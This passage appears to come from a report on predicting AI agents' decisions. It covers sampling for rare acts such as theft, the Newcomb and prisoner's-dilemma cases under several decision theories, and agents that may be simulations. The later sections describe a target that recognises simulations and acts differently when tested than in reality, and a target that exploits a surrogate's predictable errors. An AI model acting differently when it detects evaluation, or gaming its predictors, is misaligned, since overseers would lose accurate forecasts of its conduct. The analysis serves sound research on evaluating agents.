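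### Searching for rare behaviour

If a target does something with probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) runs, or roughly 3/p.

| Probability per run | Full runs needed | Cost at $2.49 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about $740 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $7,460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $74,600 |

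Measuring the rate takes even more runs. For an act with a probability of 1 in 1,000, reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes about 25,000 runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of full runs needed by concentrating them on situations where the behaviour is likely. Suppose a target steals in one situation in 1,000, and a surrogate flags 1% of situations, which include 90% of the thefts. The target then steals in 9% of the flagged situations, so 32 full runs there give a 95% chance of seeing a theft. Finding 32 flagged situations takes about 3,200 surrogate runs at 5 cents each. The total cost is about $240, compared with $7,460 for full runs alone.

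To estimate the overall rate, the predictor multiplies each result by how often that kind of situation normally occurs, divided by how often it appears in the sample. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is sometimes wrong, as long as every situation has some chance of a full run. But finding the cases the surrogate misses still takes many full runs. In the example, a tenth of the thefts occur in situations the surrogate rates as safe, and seeing even one of them would probably take about 30,000 full runs.

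*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's random outputs. It samples from a version of the model altered to produce harmful text more often, then reweights the results.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages. They studied extremely long responses and extreme repetition. To create a prompt, a fixed formula turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, using a surrogate model's internal representations of tokens. The search for long responses then works as follows:

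1. Give the target 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses.
2. Randomly alter the numbers behind those prompts and test 900 new versions, rejecting any whose response falls below the length that the first 100 reached.
3. Keep the top tenth again, and repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target length.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching that length is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long.

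Across 12 models, each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 runs. The shortest searches ended after 200 runs because at least 20 responses had already reached the threshold. The average estimates agreed with those from ordinary random sampling in four comparisons, but Eshra and colleagues did not check the method on much rarer events.

The choice of surrogate changed the estimates by a factor of up to 59. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but 0.93% of prompts built from those of Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because the surrogate here determines which prompts the target receives rather than predicting its behavior, so changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as rates in real use. A predictor would have to replace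 the random strings with situations the target is likely to face.

The staged search also needs a measure that increases gradually, such as response length. An agent either steals or doesn't, so the search has no near misses to build on unless the predictor can measure something like the probability of theft.

### Rates and single decisions

If a target cooperates with probability 0.7 in each of 10,000 independent decisions, a predictor given this probability can forecast 7,000 cooperative choices and will usually be within about 90 of the true number. But on a single decision, none of these methods can exceed the noise ceiling of 70% accuracy, because even escalation can at best provide the forecast of an exact copy.

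Correction also can't reduce the number of full runs Alice needs for her one decision about her savings. A surrogate's results correlate with the target's because some situations make both more likely to cooperate. When both face the same situation repeatedly and sample independently, their results are uncorrelated. Alice would therefore need about 100 full runs to estimate the AI's probability of cooperating with a standard error below five percentage points, however many times she ran the surrogate.

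## Does it matter to the predicted agent whether it is copied or approximated?

Whether the agent is copied or approximated can matter to it, depending on its decision theory and on whether it can tell a simulation from reality. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers only the correlation between its choice and the prediction, so a copy and an equally accurate surrogate are equivalent to it. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whether it is copied or approximated, unless it thinks it might be the copy. Under functional decision theory, the answer depends on whether the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent, which is hard to define for a surrogate.

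### The argument that the target may be the copy

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argued that even a causal reasoner should take only the opaque box if the predictor works by simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the same idea on his blog in November 2005. The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor runs a copy that goes through the target's reasoning with the same information.
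2. The target can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.
3. Whichever it is, it wants the original to get the money.
4. The copy's choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box.

Suppose the target thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. If it is the copy, one-boxing earns the original agent $1,000,000. If it is the original, one-boxing loses $1,000. The average gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory now recommends one-boxing.

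Neal also uses this argument to answer a well-known case for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box and would always advise taking both. Neal replies that if the target is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation would advise taking one box.

In the 2026 paper, Neal shows that the causal gain is $499,500 at any accuracy, because it comes only from the chance of being the copy. Under evidential decision theory, the gain is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy, because the choice is also evidence of what the other version will do. The two theories agree here, and the usual accuracy threshold disappears.

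Neal's version of the second premise relies on functionalism, the view that a detailed enough simulation of a person's thinking is itself conscious. Without that view, people who know they are conscious also know they are not the simulation, and Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical predictor. Consciousness may not matter for a program, because a target and its exact copy run the same calculation on the same input, so neither can base its choice on which one it is. This holds only if the predictor reproduces the input exactly, including any tool results.

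The third premise may also be easier to satisfy for an AI agent than for a person. Neal considers a simulated person who doesn't care what happens to the original. Such a person should decide as if they were the original, which brings back the causal case for taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the original's. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that an AI's designer would naturally care only about the real world and instruct the AI accordingly. An agent that manages a company's money would then want the real company to profit, even if the agent were a simulation.

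### Which stand-ins could the target be?

In Newcomb's problem with the standard prizes, a causal reasoner that has a chance s of being the stand-in expects to gain $1,000,000 × s and lose $1,000 × (1 − s) by one-boxing, so it should one-box when s is above about 0.1%. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma requires a higher chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an opponent that copies the stand-in's choice, a target that expects its other version to cooperate should cooperate only if s is at least 40%.

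A compressed copy probably passes this test. It reads the same context as the target and usually writes similar reasoning, so the target has little evidence that it isn't the compressed copy itself. The copy and the target may sometimes choose differently, but the causal gain doesn't depend on how often they agree.

Whether the target can tell itself apart from a distilled student depends largely on what the student learned to produce. A student trained on the target's full reasoning might also write "I may be the copy" before it decides, so the target can't tell from having that thought which of the two it is. The small model that Xu and colleagues trained produces actions without any reasoning, so a target weighing the argument can conclude that it is not such a model, and the first premise fails.

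Role-play usually violates the second premise because the predictor tells another model to forecast what the target would do. The target's context contains no such instruction, so the target can rule out being the role-player. If the predictor instead gives the other model the target's instructions without mentioning the forecast, the role-player is in much the same position as a student that reasons.

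A fitted formula takes a few numbers and returns a probability. It doesn't deliberate, so an agent that is deliberating can't be the formula. Neal's advice for prediction from statistics therefore applies, and a causal reasoner should take both boxes.

The target's earlier choices, however, may have helped to create the surrogate. Suppose a predictor trains a student on transcripts collected up to Monday and uses it on Friday. On Friday the target can no longer affect the forecast, but on the Sunday before that Monday it had a purely causal reason to commit to one-boxing, if it could make the commitment last and show up in the transcripts. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about a predictor that reads a person's DNA at birth, where causal decision theory gives the person no reason to commit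 to one-boxing at any time after birth. An AI agent whose transcripts train the next surrogate keeps getting new chances to influence forecasts of its behavior.

### Treating a surrogate as an occasional simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the self-location argument can also cover imperfect predictors. They model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and gets the answer right. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%.

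The agent decides once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails (once as the original and once as the simulation). Estimating its chance of being the simulation is therefore a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at ½, which makes the chance of being the simulation ¼. "Thirders" count the expected number of decisions. A third of these happen after heads and a third are made by the simulation, so they put both probabilities at ⅓.

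By the same method, a surrogate that is 80% accurate for both choices corresponds to a predictor that simulates 60% of the time and otherwise guesses. The chance of being the simulation is 30% for a halfer and 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% for a thirder. Both are far above 0.1%, so a causal reasoner with either belief takes one box.

For thirders, the match with evidential decision theory is exact. If the predictor simulates with probability k, the chance of being the simulation is k/(1 + k), and one-boxing is better when

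k/(1 + k) · M > 1/(1 + k) · t, or k > t/M

where M is the large prize and t the small one. Since k equals the surrogate's discrimination, this is the same threshold as under evidential decision theory.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to more complicated kinds of dependence. For example, one player's probability of cooperating might follow a curve that matches the effect of running three simulations of the other player and usually copying the majority. Their methods require the forecast to change continuously with the agent's probabilities, so they don't cover a predictor that fills the box whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to one-box. For some problems with such jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs about being simulated always makes causal decision theory agree with the best policy.

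The results show that an agent could hold such beliefs consistently, but not that it should. A predictor that uses a fitted formula never runs a simulation, so an agent that knows this has no ordinary reason to think that its choice causes the box to be filled. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with anything that it expects to act exactly as it does. That is more plausible for a student model that follows the agent's reasoning than for a formula that matches the agent's choices through an unrelated calculation.

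### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If a predictor runs the same function, changing the output would change both the choice and the forecast, so the agent should one-box, and it doesn't need to wonder whether it is the copy.

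*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls this connection subjunctive dependence. A draft of the paper argues that a player in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin should cooperate, because both run the same algorithm and a player who controls their own algorithm's output therefore also controls the twin's.

In functional decision theory, a correlation with the agent's decision matters only if it comes from something computing that same decision. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case, although a simple version of evidential decision theory implies otherwise because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory implies that the person should smoke, since the lesion doesn't compute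 their decision.

It is unclear how the theory applies to a surrogate that agrees with the target 80% of the time. Strictly, two systems that differ on even one input compute different functions. But agreement alone can't be the test, as two predictors with the same accuracy show:

- One runs an exact copy of the target, but a fault reverses one forecast in five. Its forecast depends on the target's function, so one-boxing is worth $800,000 on average and taking both boxes $201,000.
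- The other knows only which company built the target, and that company's agents usually make the same choice. Its forecast would be the same whatever the target's function returned, so the target should take both boxes.

A distilled student falls somewhere between these cases. Training made its outputs resemble the target's, but it may reach them by a different calculation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats functional similarity as a matter of degree. It defines this similarity as the information that two agents' policies share or, in another version, as how much shorter a joint description of both programs is than separate descriptions of each. Two agents built on the same base model would be similar, and so might two that arrived separately at the same solution to a task. A student model would probably score high and a simple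 formula lower. But the paper uses the measure to support evidential reasoning, so it doesn't give a functional decision theorist a way to decide which similarities to ignore.

### Is there a line between simulation and correlation?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the theory needs a sharp line between predictors that run the agent's algorithm and predictors that don't, and that no such line exists. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only the participant's nationality. That predictor runs nothing like the participant's algorithm, so functional decision theory would recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are like this. If so, the theory recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although one-boxing was a large part of its appeal.

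MacAskill describes a series of cases, starting with one in which a physical condition like the lesion both causes people to one-box and puts money in the box. In the next case, an agent observes the condition and puts the money in. The agent then becomes gradually more sophisticated until it is a full predictor. At some point a tiny change must switch the recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one, which MacAskill finds implausible.

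AI agents make this series less hypothetical. A predictor could compress a copy of the target to 8 bits per weight, then 4, then 2, replace it with smaller and smaller student models, and finally use a formula. A sudden switch would be less troubling if dependence came in degrees. Evidential decision theory also switches at an exact accuracy, but the two options are equally good at that point, so choosing the wrong one near it loses little expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a comparable scale for dependence, and they leave the theory of these counterfactuals open.

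MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a machine runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the minus sign means in that country, which nothing inside the machines determines. They compute the same function if it means "positive" and different functions if it means "negative".

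A reply in the online discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a later critique, proposes a practical test that counts two programs as related if assuming one's output makes the other's easier to work out. Under this test, notation doesn't matter, because anyone who knows what the ordinary calculator shows can work out what the foreign one shows. But learning that a participant one-boxes also makes it easier to guess their nationality, and so the forecast. The reply rules out such statistical inferences, so it still needs a way to distinguish them from the inferences it allows. It is hard to say which kind of inference applies to a student model trained on the target's past outputs.

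Abram Demski suggested replying to MacAskill in another way, by accepting that people should take both boxes when the predictor doesn't simulate them. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Neal draws the same distinction between predictors that simulate people and those that don't, but from causal premises, which is evidence against this objection. If Neal is right, people who favoured one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor may have been responding to a case that only simulation makes possible.

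MacAskill also describes a case in which the agent already knows the forecast. A person must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box costs $100. A nearly infallible predictor simulated the person, put the bomb in the left box because the simulation chose the right box, and wrote a note explaining this. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if the person's algorithm chose left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this recommendation absurd, since the person can see the bomb.

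The self-location argument suggests a partial defence of choosing left. If the simulation read the same note, the reader may be the simulation, and choosing left would then save the real person $100. But this defence depends on the third premise. A reader who cares only about being burned should choose right, because the choice between left and right matters to them only if they are real.

### Schwarz's criticisms

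The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory requires agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition.

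Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes, which is at least possible. This supposition would also be easier to apply to surrogates. If the target had been a different kind of agent, a student model trained on its transcripts would have learned different behaviour, and a formula fitted to its record would have had different coefficients. Both surrogates would count as depending on the target, whether or not they run its algorithm.

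Schwarz also disputes that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, anyone who can see the money gets $1,000 more by taking both. One-boxers do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent finds the $1 million there. Schwarz says an engineer deciding how to build an agent should include this, but that the best design would still depend on the agent's environment, because someone might reward causal reasoners and punish functional ones.

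Schwarz's alternative is to change what the agent wants. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's points as much as its own, each cares about the total, which is 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then better whatever the other twin does, and neither twin needs to know how similar they are. The agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises in a world like ours.

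### The theories compared

The table shows what each theory recommends in the standard Newcomb problem if every stand-in matches the target 80% of the time, whichever choice the target makes, and the target doesn't know the forecast.

| Stand-in | Evidential | Causal, sure it is the original | Causal, unsure which it is | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | One box | Both | One box | One box |
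| Student that writes out its reasoning | One box | Both | One box | Unsettled |
| Role-player told to make a forecast | One box | Both | Both | Unsettled |
| Fitted formula | One box | Both | Both | Both, on MacAskill's reading |

The fourth column applies to an agent that considers only stand-ins it could itself be. If the agent instead treated every surrogate as an occasional simulation, every entry in that column would be "one box".

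### If the target can recognise a simulation

In the trust game, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the target can't react to being simulated. In Newcomb's problem, a target that could react would take one box when simulated and both boxes in reality. The predictor would fill the opaque box, and the real target would leave with $1,001,000.

Full emulation would then be wrong every time. A surrogate trained on the target's real decisions could be more accurate, because its training data would show the target taking both boxes. This reverses the usual accuracy ranking of the two methods. However, the predictor needs a record of decisions that the target knew or believed were real.

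*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* shows that cooperation can fail completely when agents know whether they are in a simulation. Two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma, then play it for real. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so they know they are simulated. The real agents have just watched one, so they know they are real and that their choices can't influence each other. Both defect, as they would have without the simulation.

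The paper's solution is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down. At each level there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. An agent that has watched several simulations can't tell whether someone is watching it. If the chance of stopping at each level is 1%, the probability that the agent is real is also 1%.

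Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation below them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a probability p of being in a simulation, cooperating earns 3 points. Defecting earns 5 if the agent is real and 1 if it is simulated, because a simulated defection leads to mutual defection, so the average is 5 − 4p. Cooperation is therefore stable when p is at least 50%. At 50%, the device runs one simulation on average, compared with 99 when it has a 1% chance of refusing.

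This cooperation doesn't depend on evidential or functional reasoning, because a simulated agent's choice affects what the agents above it see and do. But the simulations must be convincing. If a clue convinced an agent that it was more than 50% likely to be real, the agent would do better to defect. The paper acknowledges that a capable agent might expose the simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. Successful simulations can also support unfair outcomes, such as one where an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by ten.

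### If the target randomises

How much a simulator can learn about a random choice depends on whether the owner makes it before deploying the agent or the agent makes it afterwards. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability ⅓, his opponent learns nothing useful by simulating it without its random numbers. If Bob instead picks at random between three robots that each always play one move, his opponent can simulate the chosen robot and learn exactly what it will play. An owner should therefore leave the random choice to the agent if they want privacy, and make it before deployment if they want others to trust the agent.

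A target can also exploit a predictor that turns probabilities into a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose the predictor reads the target's output probabilities and fills the opaque box if one-boxing is the more likely choice. A target that one-boxes with probability 0.51 always finds the $1,000,000 and gets the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. The predictor can remove this incentive by making its probability of filling the box equal to the target's probability of one-boxing. The target then gets the highest average payoff by always one-boxing.

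A predictor that runs several copies and follows the majority creates a much weaker incentive of the same kind. Neal analyses a predictor that runs three simulations. If the other two simulations are certain to one-box, a simulated participant's choice can't change the prediction, leaving only the extra $1,000 a real participant would get by taking both boxes. The best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which earns about eight cents more than always one-boxing. Neal uses this difference to argue that the original and its simulations are separate decision-makers who need not all make the same choice.

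### If the target knows where the surrogate is wrong

An agent can't exploit a predictor's random errors. Neal imagines an accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box. No participant has reason to think the assistant is more likely to make a mistake in their case. If the simulation instead fails whenever a participant thinks of a particular argument, anyone who thinks of that argument and knows about the fault can beat the predictor.

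A surrogate's errors are often predictable. Suppose a surrogate was trained on English transcripts in which the target almost always one-boxed, and it predicts one-boxing for every problem in German. It might still be 80% accurate overall. But a target that knows this and receives the problem in German knows that the opaque box is full, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. An exact copy run on the same input doesn't make such errors, so it is harder to exploit.

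The target's owner may be able to influence which method the predictor uses. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that a hostile owner might withhold details of an agent or make it hard to analyse, while an owner who wants trust might make it easier to understand or help to pay for the simulation. Honest agents lose business to false alarms, as Bobble did in the trust game, so an agent that intends to cooperate has a practical reason to prefer an exact copy to an approximation, whichever decision theory it follows.
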